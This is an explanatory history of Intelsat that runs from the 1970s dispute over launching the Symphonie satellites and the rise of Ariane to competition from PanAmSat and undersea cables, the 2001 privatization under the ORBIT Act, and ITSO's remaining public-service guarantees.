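France first described Symphonie as experimental, which helped its request for American assistance. French officials soon admitted privately that they saw it as the start of an operational system. According to the CIA, one official said in early 1968 that the satellites would go into regular service after testing, but by the end of the year he said that France had dropped this plan and might build a successor. In 1969 France asked how the United States would react if Symphonie were used to carry calls between African countries, feed African traffic into Intelsat and distribute television in Africa.

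This raised the question of what counted as a region. France argued that shared history and language could define a region just as geography could, so a European system could include French-speaking Africa. Many of those countries were the kind of customer Intelsat existed to serve, and France already had close political and commercial ties with them. The Americans saw the proposal as a way for France to keep its influence over its former colonies' communications.

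### The conditions for a launch

In 1968 Symphonie's directors asked NASA to sell them two launches. NASA replied that October that it would do so if both sides agreed the satellites were experimental. Any later operational service would have to follow Intelsat's rules. The directors took this to mean that the United States would not launch an operational successor, and they chose Europa II, a European rocket that was still in development. To keep within the rocket's limit of about 400 pounds, the designers had to remove one of Symphonie's three transmitting antennas. The project's cost rose from an estimated $40 million in 1967 to almost $130 million in 1970.

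American officials also worried that launching Canada's proposed domestic satellite would set a precedent. They feared that if they launched it before the Intelsat conference without protecting Intelsat's interests, France would demand the same treatment for Symphonie. If they replied that Canada's satellite was domestic and Symphonie was not, Europeans could answer that the distinction favored large countries. A satellite serving Canada could cover a greater distance than one linking several European states, but would face no economic harm test.

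The argument then moved from Symphonie to future European satellites. On 2 October 1970, Under Secretary of State U. Alexis Johnson wrote to Théodore Lefèvre, the Belgian minister who led the European negotiators. Johnson said that the United States would launch a European satellite if Intelsat made no negative finding, regardless of how the United States itself voted. On 5 February 1971, he wrote that Intelsat would have to make a positive finding by a two-thirds majority.

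The new wording reversed the burden of winning votes. If all 77 members had voted, the result would have been:

| American condition | Votes Europe needed for a launch |
|---|---|
| No two-thirds vote against the satellite (October 1970) | 26 |
| A two-thirds vote for the satellite (February 1971) | 52 |

The European group that negotiated with the United States in 1964 represented 22 governments, so 26 votes were within reach. To get 52, Europe would have needed the support of many developing countries, including some that feared regional systems would make Intelsat more expensive for them. COMSAT and the American aerospace industry had pressed for the stricter condition, which also gave Intelsat's recommendation nearly the force of a veto, because Europe could not act without a launch.

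The launch talks initially overlapped with an American offer to let Europe help develop the space shuttle. The United States wanted Europe to contribute at least 10 percent of the estimated $10 billion cost. Lefèvre noted that this was about as much as Europe would spend to develop its own launcher, so Europe could hardly afford both. In September 1971 the United States made launches available whether or not Europe contributed to the shuttle, but it kept the condition that Intelsat approve a regional system by a two-thirds majority.

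American officials also applied the economic harm test to a European plan. The proposed system would carry telephone calls, data and television within Western Europe, but only television to a wider area that included North Africa, Lebanon and Israel. They expected "measurable, but not significant, economic harm" from it and said they would oppose it if it offered the wider area anything more than television. In June 1972 Alexis Johnson went further and refused to accept the wider area as a European region. He also objected to the effect on Intelsat's charges and to the satellite's position in orbit.

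In October 1972, President Nixon set out a general policy that the United States would launch foreign satellites that were peaceful and consistent with the relevant international agreements. Many Europeans thought this made Intelsat's recommendations binding in practice. American officials emphasized the flexibility the policy left them, which did little to reassure customers who had to commit to a design years before launch.

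Europa II failed on its first launch in November 1971, and the European governments canceled it in April 1973. Symphonie's directors then asked the United States and the Soviet Union for help. The Soviet Union could not offer a launch before 1976, so they accepted the American terms. The agreement, published as *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites* (1974), took effect on 24 June 1974. France and West Germany confirmed that the satellites were experimental and promised to follow Intelsat's decisions if they became operational. NASA launched one in December 1974 and the other in August 1975.

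The United States agreed to launch Symphonie on terms that prevented it from becoming a commercial rival to Intelsat, although people sometimes claim that it refused the launch. France had wavered on making Symphonie a commercial rival years before it accepted those terms.

### How far the dispute led to Ariane

In July 1973, eleven months before the Symphonie agreement, European governments decided to develop Ariane, the rocket that ended their dependence on American launches. Historians generally agree that American launch policy influenced the decision but disagree on how much. André Lebeau, a former head of the French space agency, made the strongest claim, that the governments would never have agreed to Ariane if the United States had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions.

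The documents support part of this claim. The European agreement on Ariane lists the need to launch "application satellites," which include communications satellites, as one of its reasons. In late 1971 the European Space Research Organisation, which ran Europe's satellite programs, had also agreed to prefer European rockets if they cost no more than 125 percent of the foreign price. If the United States refused a launch, members could pay the full cost of a European one, including development. The risk of an American refusal had therefore become part of the economic case for a European rocket.

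But Europe had begun working on its own launcher before the dispute. Governments started negotiating over the Europa rocket in 1960 and ratified an agreement in 1964, a year before the first American restrictions on satellite technology. France also wanted independence from the United States in other fields, including nuclear weapons. It would probably have supported a European rocket even if NASA had offered to launch Symphonie unconditionally.

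The other governments were harder to persuade. The Los Angeles Times' *Ambitious New Programs Planned* describes a European program in ruins after Europa's failures, with some people ready to give up on space and others hoping to become junior partners of the United States. France won the other governments over partly by promising to pay most of the new rocket's cost. The final bargain also included a laboratory for the space shuttle, which West Germany wanted, and a maritime satellite, which Britain wanted.

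The launch conditions therefore mattered most for persuading countries other than France. Britain had argued for years that American rockets were cheaper, and a guaranteed launch would have made that argument much stronger. Without a guarantee, Ariane's supporters could say that a low price was no use if the United States might refuse the launch. Lebeau may be right that an unconditional offer would have stopped Ariane, because the bargain was uncertain until the end. But the conditions would not have produced Ariane without French money and concessions to the other governments.

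The US policy worked in the short term by keeping Symphonie experimental, but it failed in the longer term because it helped create Ariane, a launch supplier with no reason to protect Intelsat. By the mid-1990s, Ariane had most of the world's commercial launch market.

### Intersputnik and the regional systems

The first rival international organization came from the Soviet bloc. In November 1971 the Soviet Union, seven other communist states in Eastern Europe and Asia, and Cuba founded Intersputnik. The Soviet Union had its own rockets and did not belong to Intelsat, so neither American launch policy nor Article XIV could stop it. Intersputnik first used Molniya satellites, which followed long elliptical orbits, and began using geostationary satellites in 1978. It mainly served the Soviet Union's political allies and remained tiny compared with Intelsat, according to Forethought.

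Poland and East Germany were unlikely to become large Intelsat customers in the 1970s, so Intersputnik took little business from Intelsat, but it did give developing countries another potential supplier. Vietnam and Nicaragua, which belonged to Intelsat, are also Intersputnik members today, so governments did not have to choose only one organization.

Intelsat first faced competition from its own members in the 1970s, when they began launching domestic satellite systems. Canada put its first domestic satellite into orbit in 1972 on an American rocket, and the United States and Indonesia soon followed. Article XIV required only a technical review of these systems, even if they took domestic traffic that Intelsat might otherwise have carried. They did limited damage to Intelsat because its main business was international. But Indonesia later offered capacity on its Palapa satellites to neighboring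 countries, which showed that a domestic system could grow into a regional one.

Western Europe and the Arab states created the two best-known regional organizations, Eutelsat and Arabsat. European governments planned from the mid-1970s to carry part of their internal telephone traffic and television exchange by satellite. Eutelsat began operating its first satellite in 1983 after an Ariane launch. Arabsat's first two satellites followed in 1985, one on Ariane and the other on the American space shuttle. By then Ariane was competing with American launchers, so the United States had much less to gain by refusing a customer.

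The economic harm test did not keep any of these systems out of service, but it could still lead a government to reduce its plans to avoid a dispute. American objections to telephone service beyond Western Europe encouraged such a reduction. The members had good reasons to be lenient, however. Those with regional plans of their own would not want a strict precedent, and each government had one vote in the Assembly regardless of how much money Intelsat stood to lose. The test probably gave Intelsat time to adjust and some information about its rivals, rather than real protection from them.

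### PanAmSat and the American decision of 1984

The next challenge came from PanAmSat, an American company. René Anselmo, who ran the Spanish International Network, a television business that later became Univision, had trouble finding satellite transmission at a reasonable price. He founded PanAmSat in 1984 to provide it and financed the company himself. Television suited a new entrant better than telephone service because a broadcaster could send one program to many stations, whereas a telephone administration had to complete every call.

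Anselmo needed a change in American policy because the government had supported a single system for more than twenty years. In November 1984, President Reagan decided that separate international satellite systems were required in the national interest. The treaty still required the United States to consult Intelsat about each system. The FCC also barred the new companies from connecting to public telephone networks, which protected the largest part of Intelsat's business. The FCC relaxed this restriction during the 1990s.

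PanAmSat, an American company, entered the market in June 1988 by launching its first satellite on an Ariane rocket at a heavily discounted price. The United States had earlier used launch conditions to protect Intelsat, and those conditions had encouraged Europe to develop Ariane.

PanAmSat remained a small competitor at first. It had only one satellite in orbit until July 1994, and its next launch after that failed. A 1997 merger with Hughes's satellite business added nine more satellites, though many of them served the American domestic market. Intelsat, by comparison, had 17 satellites in 2000. In 2005 the company Intelsat agreed to buy PanAmSat, which by then carried more television channels than any other satellite company.

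### Competition from optical fiber

Fiber-optic cables were a greater threat to Intelsat's telephone revenue. The first one across the Atlantic, TAT-8, opened in December 1988 and could carry about 40,000 calls at once, compared with Early Bird's 240. Cables also avoided the noticeable delay on a call that travels to geostationary orbit and back.

Article XIV did not protect Intelsat from competition by cables because it covered only separate satellites. Telephone companies did not have to consult the Assembly before moving calls to a cable, however much revenue Intelsat would lose. Several of Intelsat's largest investors, including the British and French telephone companies, were also owners of the TAT-8 cable. As customers, they had a strong incentive to use the cheaper link, even if this reduced the value of their investment in Intelsat.

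Cables were cheapest on routes with enough traffic to fill them, so they took the busy routes whose revenue had subsidized Intelsat's less busy ones. Forethought reports that Intelsat lost telephone calls between fixed points to fiber in the 1990s and concentrated on other services, especially in places without cables.

According to Forethought, Intelsat had held a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade. By 1999, 92 percent of COMSAT's revenue from Intelsat service came from markets that the FCC considered competitive. Nearly all of the American business that had supported Intelsat's charges therefore came from customers who had alternatives.

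### How a rival could undercut the average price

Suppose Intelsat has 80 circuits on a busy route, each costing 2 a year, and 20 on a thin route, each costing 10. To cover its total cost of 360 with a uniform price, it must charge 3.60 per circuit. Each busy circuit then contributes 1.60 to the thin route, where each circuit receives a subsidy of 6.40.

Now a rival offers circuits on the busy route for 3. It may be less efficient than Intelsat, which can provide the same circuit for 2, but its price is still lower than the uniform charge. As customers leave, the charge that Intelsat needs depends on whether it can save the cost of their circuits:

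| Circuits left on the busy route | Charge if Intelsat saves those costs | Charge if it has already spent the money |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 40 | 4.67 | 6.00 |
| 0 | 10.00 | 18.00 |

The last column is more realistic in the short run, because most of the money goes into building and launching a satellite before anyone uses it. Each increase gives the remaining customers on busy routes another reason to leave. Once they have all left, the customers on thin routes must pay the full cost of their own routes, plus the cost of any satellites the others left behind.

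Intelsat could instead charge 2 on the busy route and 10 on the thin one. This would defeat the inefficient rival but end the subsidy. The treaty's uniform-rate clause also prohibited it, unless the Board could treat the two routes as different types of use.

Or Intelsat could lower the uniform charge to 3. If everyone stayed, its revenue would be 300, leaving a loss of 60. Signatories owned Intelsat in proportion to their use, so this loss would cost them 0.60 a circuit and they would still pay 3.60 in total. The lower charge would please users that had not invested, but it would give a Signatory no lasting reason to stay, because the Signatory could move its traffic to the rival for 3 and reduce its share in Intelsat.

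Forethought finds that Intelsat lowered its prices to meet competition in developed countries, and that its uniform pricing rule extended the lower prices to developing countries. Competition therefore did not immediately make service more expensive for developing countries, unlike in the simplest version of the example. New satellites with more capacity also reduced the cost of each circuit. But, as in the example, wealthy members could still get service elsewhere without helping to pay for thin routes, and their declining support became one of the reasons for privatizing Intelsat.

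### The arguments over competition

Intelsat's defenders had a sound economic argument that rivals could win busy routes even if they cost more to run, because they did not have to serve unprofitable ones. Malaysia had feared this outcome in 1969. The CIA noted that governments could also give a regional system an unfair advantage by subsidizing it, while Intelsat had to support itself.

The technical argument for a single system was weaker. Officials at first feared that several systems would interfere with each other's signals, but by 1970 the CIA thought the systems could probably avoid this. Coordinating frequencies and orbital positions did not require common ownership.

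Supporters of competition argued that protecting Intelsat also protected the telephone monopolies that sold its services. The argument was strong in the United States, where COMSAT's markups could be very large. Anselmo, for example, had difficulty finding affordable television transmission. A second supplier could put pressure on the intermediary's prices as well as Intelsat's, which the uniform charge could not do.

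They could also question whether the subsidy was worth protecting, because it did not depend on need and might never reach callers. PanAmSat and the cable companies could offer new capacity, including to developing countries, without asking Intelsat's largest owners to approve the investment.

Both sides were partly right, because they were discussing different problems. Competition could reduce excessive prices, but it would not make anyone pay for a route that lost money. Governments could have addressed both problems with an explicit levy. In the example above, a charge of 1.60 on every busy circuit, whoever supplied it, would raise 128 and keep the price for thin-route users at 3.60. A busy customer would pay 3.60 with Intelsat and 4.60 with the less efficient rival, so the rival could win only by cutting its costs below Intelsat's. But governments would have had to collect the levy from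 the operators of cables and competing satellites, and the treaty gave Intelsat no power to tax them.

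## Why and how Intelsat was privatized in 2001

Intelsat's members agreed in 1999 to turn it into an ordinary company and to protect its most dependent customers by contract, instead of putting a levy on cables and rival satellites. At the time, the US Congress was working on a law to make them privatize it. It took another five years for governments to ratify the treaty changes and for the original owners to sell their stakes.

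### New Skies and the decision of 1999

The members first privatized only part of Intelsat. In 1998 it transferred five satellites to New Skies Satellites, a new private company in the Netherlands (Clinton 2000, *Statement on Signing the Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications*). Galloway (1996), in *Privatizing an International Cooperative?*, had expected such a division, with market forces governing some services and a different form of organization for the more collective ones. But Intelsat kept its treaty, its legal immunities and most of its satellites, so its rivals continued to press for further privatization.

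In June 1997 Representative Thomas Bliley introduced a bill to stop intergovernmental organizations from selling commercial satellite service. Katkin notes that Intelsat opposed the bill and many of its competitors supported it. The House passed it in 1998 by 403 votes to 16, but the Senate did not take it up. Conny Kullman, Intelsat's Director General, told Congress that year that Intelsat was more handicapped than privileged, because it had to serve remote places its competitors could ignore and could sell only wholesale capacity, not complete services to end users.

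In October 1999 the 143 member governments agreed to privatize Intelsat fully by early 2001. In January 2000 Intelsat LLC, a new Delaware company owned by the Signatories, asked the FCC to license Intelsat's 17 satellites and ten planned ones. The members had thus already chosen privatization, though under the threat of legislation, when Congress passed its law in March. Katkin writes that Congress mandated the privatization, but his own chronology shows this order of events.

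### The tests and deadlines in the ORBIT Act

The State Department thought a law was now unnecessary and might harm the negotiations. Representative John Dingell warned that the United States could not impose its will on 143 countries "by legislative fiat." Congress passed the law anyway, and Clinton signed it on 17 March 2000.

The U.S. Congress's *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (2000), or ORBIT Act, worked through the FCC's licenses because it could not change the treaty. When Intelsat or its successor applied to provide "non-core" services to, from or within the United States, the FCC had to decide whether the privatization would harm American competition. If the privatization did not meet the Act's criteria, the FCC had to find that it would, and restrict or refuse those services. Non-core services included private lines for businesses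 and permanent television channels, but not ordinary telephone calls over the public network or occasional television broadcasts. The Act also protected services that American security agencies needed.

The main criteria were:

- The successor had to be a stock corporation under the laws of a country with effective competition rules and open satellite markets.
- It had to give up Intelsat's immunities and any preferential access to orbital positions.
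- Most of its directors had to be independent of the Signatories.
- No intergovernmental organization could own any part of it.
- Rival satellites had to go through the ITU's technical procedures instead of Article XIV(d) of the Intelsat treaty, which contained the economic harm test.

The Act set separate rules for New Skies, which could not share officers or employees with Intelsat and had to offer shares to the public by July 2000, or July 2001 with an extension. In practice, Congress and the FCC were much more flexible about time limits than about the form of the new company:

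| Requirement | Time limit in the Act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's privatization | 1 April 2001 | Transfer on 18 July 2001 |
| Public sale of the successor's shares | About 1 October 2001, or 31 December 2002 at the latest | Congress accepted a private sale instead, which closed on 28 January 2005 |
| Ban on a merger with New Skies | 11 years after privatization | Congress lifted the ban in July 2005 |

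### How market access replaced votes

The United States could no longer have forced privatization through Intelsat's voting rules. By 1999 its investment share had fallen to about 22 percent, too little to block a weighted Board vote by itself, and it had one vote among 143 in the Assembly. But it still controlled the American half of every circuit to the United States, as in the Cuban case. If Intelsat had refused to privatize, the FCC could have forbidden an American carrier to complete a private line from New York to a bank in Lagos, even if Intelsat and the Nigerian telephone administration had agreed to it. Other members, as well as COMSAT, would therefore have lost traffic if Intelsat had refused.

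Some restrictions applied as soon as Clinton signed the Act. Until it privatized, Intelsat could not add direct-to-home satellite television or services in certain new frequency bands, and the Act required the US government to oppose its requests for orbital positions for those services. As a reward for privatization, Intelsat's successor could enter the US domestic market, which had been closed to Intelsat.

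The Act also let the FCC put pressure on individual governments outside the World Trade Organization (WTO). When an American telephone company sends a call abroad, it pays a settlement rate to the foreign company that completes the call. If a country obstructed private satellites or did not support privatization, the FCC could forbid American companies to pay its telephone company more than the cost of completing the call. A poor country's telephone ministry could have lost much more from this than it could gain from its small vote in Intelsat.

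This power had limits, and the threat was probably most useful while the United States did not have to carry it out. Clinton said he would treat the Act's instructions on foreign negotiations as advisory. In August 2000 the European Commission questioned whether the Act was compatible with American trade commitments and warned that it might bring a case at the WTO. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004), a report by the office that audits federal programs for Congress, found that no one filed a complaint, because Intelsat met the conditions and the FCC never had to exclude it.

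### The transfer of satellites and orbital rights

In November 2000 the Assembly of Parties unanimously approved the terms of privatization and the necessary treaty amendments. The unanimous vote is weak evidence that governments agreed freely, since they all knew what Congress had threatened. The Assembly chose a holding company in Bermuda, Intelsat Ltd., whose subsidiary, Intelsat LLC, would hold the American licenses. The Board had chosen Britain as a fallback in case the American terms got worse before the transfer, which presumably gave Intelsat some bargaining power with the FCC.

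A satellite also needs a registered orbital position and frequencies. The ITU accepts registrations only from governments, so the United States had filed Intelsat's, and the ITU had listed them separately from those of other American satellites. With the transfer, Intelsat's registrations moved to the ordinary American registry. Under the amended treaty, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), which keeps its original date, the members kept the rights until the United States accepted the amendments, which it did on 1 June 2001. If the company later went bankrupt or gave up the frequencies, the treaty allowed the United States to reassign them only to an operator that had signed a public services agreement.

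The FCC approved the privatization plan in May 2001. According to GAO, the FCC found that the company would have no immunities, that its directors would have legal duties to the company, and that most of them would be independent of the Signatories. It also accepted the shareholders' agreement as sufficient evidence that a public share sale would follow. The 1 April deadline had already passed by then. Because meeting it was one of the criteria, a strict regulator could have counted the delay as a failure.

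On 18 July 2001, Intelsat transferred its satellites and nearly all its other assets, contracts and debts to the new company. Katkin gives the value of the assets as $3.0 billion. Each Signatory received shares in proportion to its investment.

### Ratification after the fact

Under the two-thirds rule, 96 countries had to accept the treaty amendments. The 96th did so on 1 September 2004, and the amendments entered into force on 30 November 2004, more than three years after the transfer. Until then, the 1971 treaty still formally made Intelsat responsible for a satellite system it no longer owned. The Operating Agreement was also to end only when the amendments took effect.

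This date falls outside the eighteen-month limit in Article XVII(f) of the 1971 treaty. The Assembly's meeting ended on 17 November 2000, so the period would have expired on 17 May 2002, about thirty months before the amendments took effect. The members had either removed the limit earlier or disregarded it.

The corresponding clause in the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, now Article XV(f), keeps a minimum wait of eight months but has no maximum. The members may have changed the limit earlier, but they could also have deleted the maximum in the amendments of 2000. If they deleted it then, the new clause could hardly have made the amendments that created it valid. ITSO, the intergovernmental body that remained, treated the amendments' entry into force as valid and announced it as the last treaty step in the restructuring.

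### How the Signatories sold out

With ordinary shares, ownership no longer depended on use. A former Signatory could now move its traffic to a cable, keep its shares and profit when the company charged other countries more. A country that sold its shares but still depended on the satellites would receive none of the profit from the prices it paid.

Ownership changed little at first. GAO found that former Signatories held 86.1 percent of the shares at the transfer and still held 76.6 percent in May 2004. COMSAT, which the aerospace company Lockheed Martin had bought in 2000, was the largest owner with 21.8 percent. Rivals worried that telephone companies would favor a supplier they had invested in. According to Katkin, the American military was concerned that Iraq and Iran were among the part owners of satellites it used.

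The public share sale never took place. The FCC and Congress postponed it repeatedly, and in December 2003 the FCC threatened to revoke Intelsat's American licenses if the company missed the latest deadline. Intelsat registered a share sale in March 2004, then withdrew it in May. That August it agreed to sell itself to four private investors, and in October Congress changed the ORBIT Act to allow the private sale.

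The Act restricted the company's business in the meantime. In 2004 the company bought satellites over North America that were already carrying television direct to homes. The FCC ordered it to stop this service within 180 days because the former Signatories still owned too much of the company. The FCC later extended the deadline to March 2005. The sale to the investors in January solved the problem, and the FCC confirmed in April that the company had met the final ownership condition.

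The investors paid $3 billion in cash and took on $2 billion in debt. A Signatory that had kept a 0.05 percent share would have received about $1.5 million, and COMSAT's 21.8 percent would have been worth about $654 million. Under the old rules, Signatories could recover only the depreciated cost of their investment. Four days before the sale closed, the company borrowed $2.55 billion by selling notes, so its new owners had large interest payments to cover.

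### Why the members gave up the cooperative

The amended treaty's preamble gives competition as the members' official reason for privatizing Intelsat, and the figures support it. By 1999 there were more than 200 commercial satellites in geostationary orbit, and Intelsat owned only 17 of them. According to FCC figures that Katkin cites, cables carried three times as much ordinary telephone traffic as satellites and six times as much private-line traffic in 1996 on American overseas routes, excluding Canada and Mexico.

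Cooperatives can compete, but the Board gave seven reasons for thinking that Intelsat could not compete as one. These reasons, along with competition itself, help explain why the members chose a private company. Intelsat's prices responded slowly to the market, its owners' unlimited liability made them cautious, and competitors could follow its slow deliberations. It could not raise capital on stock markets and had difficulty exploiting its intellectual property. Governments determined who sold its services, and each Signatory's investment depended on its use of Intelsat.

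The link between investment and use became a handicap for Intelsat once Signatories could buy service elsewhere. A Signatory that moved more traffic to Intelsat also had to buy a larger share of it, whereas a rival charged only for the service. This is one of the strongest explanations for privatization, because a rule that had worked well in a near-monopoly could drive members away once there was competition.

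The importance of the uniform charge is less clear. GAO's *Competition in International Satellite Communications* (1996) reported that many Signatories saw universal service at nondiscriminatory prices and the intergovernmental structure as handicaps. In its list, the Board blamed inflexible prices on the organization's cumbersome structure and did not mention the subsidy. But members who wanted to stop subsidizing routes with little traffic had good reason to prefer this more diplomatic explanation, so the omission does not show that the subsidy was unimportant.

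Competitors saw Intelsat's status as an unfair advantage. It paid no national income tax, and courts generally could not hear lawsuits against it. A would-be rival, Alpha Lyracom, accused COMSAT and Intelsat of organizing a boycott and setting prices without regard to cost, but an American appeals court dismissed the case in 1991 because both were immune. Many Signatories were also the regulators who decided which satellites could serve their countries. The rivals' complaint is compatible with Intelsat's own, because immunities and ties to regulators could help it keep old customers even while slow decisions and a shortage of capital made it hard to win new ones. But the rivals' complaint explains the support for privatization in Congress better than it explains the members' decision to privatize, because the members benefited from the immunities.

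Changes among the owners probably mattered more. By 2000, 63 private Signatories already held about 70 percent of Intelsat's equity, and the 80 government-owned ones held 30 percent. A telephone company with its own shareholders had reason to want shares it could sell at market value.

The end of the Cold War is a weaker explanation. It removed one of the original American reasons for supporting a global system, but President Reagan had approved competing systems during the Cold War, and the Board's seven reasons were all commercial or organizational.

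Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) offers a more general theory and uses Intelsat as one of its cases. According to a review by the political scientist Robert Keohane, Lipscy argues that competition among international institutions explains how willing they are to accept fundamental change. The privatization fits this theory well. The 1973 agreements fit it less well, because Intelsat's members reduced American control before any rival carried much traffic, although the Europeans were already threatening to build a competing system.

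The most plausible account is that most of the large investors favored privatization by 1999 because of competition and private ownership, and that American pressure affected its timing and form. Without the ORBIT Act, the members would probably still have created a company, but the Signatories might have kept control of it for much longer.

### Prices and service after privatization

Clinton expected privatization to bring consumers more innovation, lower prices and a wider choice of services, but many poorer countries feared that a private owner would raise prices or drop unprofitable routes. For some of them, Intelsat was the only link to the rest of the world. In 1999 John Sponyoe, a Lockheed Martin executive, told the Senate that developing countries doubted Intelsat's competitors had much commercial interest in meeting their small needs.

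To answer these fears, the Assembly required the company to offer lifeline contracts to countries that were poor or had few telephone lines. In November 2000 the Assembly found that 69 members qualified on these grounds. Katkin explains that the contracts generally kept charges at pre-privatization levels until 2013, while customers had to commit to only one year at a time.

The contracts protected customers from price increases but did not preserve the uniform charge. The amended treaty defines nondiscriminatory access as "fair and equal opportunity to access the Company's system" and does not require the same rate for the same type of use. If the market price had fallen by half, a lifeline customer could have paid the guaranteed price while a large customer negotiated a price half as high. The fixed price was most useful where no competitor was bringing prices down.

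In 2005 Katkin found that Intelsat still served every country and territory and that none was at risk of losing its connection. But the finding covered only the first four years after privatization, and new owners had just taken over and added debt.

GAO interviewed five satellite companies in 2004, and all reported better access to foreign markets. They credited WTO agreements, and two also credited the privatization of national telephone companies. Only one thought the ORBIT Act had helped, by breaking the ownership link between telephone companies and Intelsat. The FCC was more positive, but it was reporting on a law it enforced. It told Congress that American goals for a competitive market "are being met."

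The evidence on prices is less favorable to Clinton's prediction. Satellite Today (2011) described a GAO report on satellite capacity for the US government, which found that coverage and available bandwidth had raised prices much more than mergers had. GAO saw a greater risk in operators buying the companies that resold their capacity, because an operator could then charge its subsidiary's competitors more. The treaty organization, as a wholesaler, could not have done this. These findings concern a wealthy customer with unusual needs, so they don't show whether a telephone ministry in Mali paid more or less than it would have under the old system.

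The number of independent suppliers also fell. Satellite Today's *With ORBIT Act Restrictions Lifted, Will Consolidation Follow?* (2005) reported that President Bush had signed a law removing the ban on a merger between the company Intelsat and New Skies, though observers did not expect one soon. Intelsat agreed to buy PanAmSat the same year. Cables still limited what a larger satellite company could charge on busy routes, but countries without a cable had less protection from higher prices once their lifeline contracts ended.

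## What remains of the access guarantee since 2001

When the satellites passed to the company Intelsat in July 2001, the member governments remained in a much smaller body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO). Its main task is to make sure that whoever runs the old Intelsat system keeps serving every country. ITSO owns no satellites and sells no service. It lists 149 member states, 45 of them in Africa, and charges them no membership fee. It depends on the company it supervises to pay its running costs.

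### The company's three duties

On the day of the transfer, ITSO and the company signed a contract called the Public Services Agreement. ITSO's *Report of the Director General on the Amended Article XII (C)(II)* (2018) reprints the text. Its opening clauses treat the company's public duties as the price of the assets it received. There are three duties:

- **Global coverage and connectivity:** Any country must be able to connect with any other through the company's satellites.
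- **Lifeline customers:** The company must honor the contracts that protect its most dependent customers.
- **Nondiscriminatory access:** Every country must have a "fair and equal opportunity" to use the system.

The coverage duty is the most precise. The company meets it by providing capacity from at least one satellite over each of the Atlantic, Indian and Pacific Oceans, within specified parts of the geostationary orbit. Three satellites could therefore be enough. The clause sets no minimum capacity, so a country could have a guaranteed connection and still be short of circuits.

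Under the access duty, the company breaks the agreement if it denies a country "full and complete access" to any of its services for non-commercial reasons. This rule applies to all of the company's services, whereas the 1971 treaty did not guarantee access to every service.

National law can override all three duties. If a law prevents the company from serving a country, the company only has to make its best efforts, on a commercial basis, to limit the harm. ITSO's members include Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. American sanctions could oblige the company to refuse a customer in one of those countries, and the refusal would not breach its duties.

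### What replaced equal rates

The Public Services Agreement lets the company sell "on a commercial basis" instead of at the uniform charge. The agreement defines that phrase as the usual practice of the telecommunications industry, which includes discounts for large and long-term buyers.

Suppose Intelsat charges a multinational carrier $2,000 a month per unit for 100 units of capacity on a ten-year contract, and asks a small country's telephone ministry for $5,000 a month for one unit. The old rule would have prohibited this if both buyers used the capacity in the same way. The new rule probably allows it as long as the ministry could have had the lower price by also buying 100 units for ten years, even though it can't use that much capacity.

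The members also lost much of their ability to enforce the promise themselves:

| | 1971 agreements | Public Services Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Same rate for the same type of use | Ordinary commercial terms |
| Who can start arbitration | Member governments and Signatories | ITSO or the company |
| What arbitrators can do about unfair treatment | Declare Intelsat's decision void | Order the company to correct a breach, largely in its own way |

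Members can still ask ITSO to treat some domestic services like international ones, for example where difficult terrain separates parts of a country. ITSO's *Tentative Agenda* (2025) lists such requests from the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Denmark for the 2026 Assembly. Approval would give these services the same protection as international ones, which no longer includes an equal rate.

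### The end of the lifeline contracts

The lifeline contracts, which generally froze charges until 2013, were the members' substitute for equal rates. The 69 members that qualified in 2000 may not all have signed one, because a country on a route with falling prices had little reason to freeze its charges.

ITSO had a limited role in these contracts. The company decided whether an applicant qualified, and ITSO reviewed the decision and reported to its members. If a customer had a dispute with the company, ITSO could mediate or help the customer prepare for arbitration. The customer had to bring the case itself, even if it was a poor country's telephone ministry facing a large satellite company.

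By October 2025 the lifeline contract was "no longer in force," according to ITSO's *DG Contribution on Updates to the Recommendations from the Working Group* (2025). The company's lifeline duty was a promise to honor such contracts, so very little of it remained once they ended. The coverage clause still mentions lifeline customers, but it offers them the same connection as everyone else, with no special price or fixed amount of capacity.

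ITSO still lists service to lifeline customers among the company's duties. Its working group asked for "appropriate measures" to keep this service going. In ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre las posibles revisiones al Acuerdo* (2026), a report on possible changes to the Public Services Agreement, the Director General suggested that any future version state the continuing duty more clearly. The suggestion makes sense, but a clearer duty to connect poor countries would not restore the price protection they had until 2013.

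### Arbitration under the agreement

If ITSO thinks the company has broken the agreement, it must first try to negotiate. It can demand a meeting with the company's managers within 30 days, and with its directors at their next regular meeting. If negotiation fails, either side can start arbitration in Washington under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce.

The arbitrator can find the company in default, order it to correct the problem and keep the case open to check that it does. But the company can choose how to correct it, within reason, and the order must not unduly restrict the company's "commercial flexibility." The arbitrator can, however, directly order the company to hand over the reports it owes.

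Only ITSO and the company have rights under the contract. A government that believes the company has treated it unfairly has to persuade ITSO to act, whereas before 2001 it could have brought the case itself.

### The Parties' Common Heritage

The members can also enforce the guarantee through the orbital positions and radio frequencies that Intelsat acquired before privatization, which ITSO calls the Parties' Common Heritage. The United States and Britain hold the ITU registrations for these positions and frequencies and license the company to use them.

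In February 2008 the FCC granted a petition from ITSO and added a condition to Intelsat's American licenses. Any successor to Intelsat as license holder under the ITSO treaty had to accept the Public Services Agreement. This protected the agreement's duties much better than the contract alone, because a buyer that rejected them would lose the right to use the licensed frequencies.

The members had already approved a similar rule in March 2007, as an amendment to Article XII(c)(ii) of the treaty. If the company gives up a frequency, misuses it or declares bankruptcy, the United States and Britain may authorize only an operator that has signed a public services agreement with ITSO. Two-thirds of the members had to accept the amendment at home, which took more than nine years. Approvals from Nepal and Sri Lanka reached that threshold in October 2016, and the amendment took effect on 16 January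 2017.

The members lost two orbital positions over the Pacific while they waited. ITSO told them in June 2015 that the frequencies at 178 degrees east were gone. On 12 January 2017, four days before the amendment took effect, the United States asked the ITU to cancel those at 177 degrees east. ITSO found out during a routine check. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that American officials wanted to avoid the new rule. Both positions were in the part of the orbit where the company must keep at least one Pacific satellite. Losing them left fewer places from which to meet that duty, but did not by itself break the agreement.

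The ITU deletes frequencies that stay unused for too long, so the amendment can save a position only if another operator has a suitable satellite and will accept the public duties attached to the position. The Director General was therefore optimistic in 2018 when he thought the amendment should make further losses preventable. The company sometimes kept a position in use through temporary arrangements with other operators, as it did at 157 degrees east.

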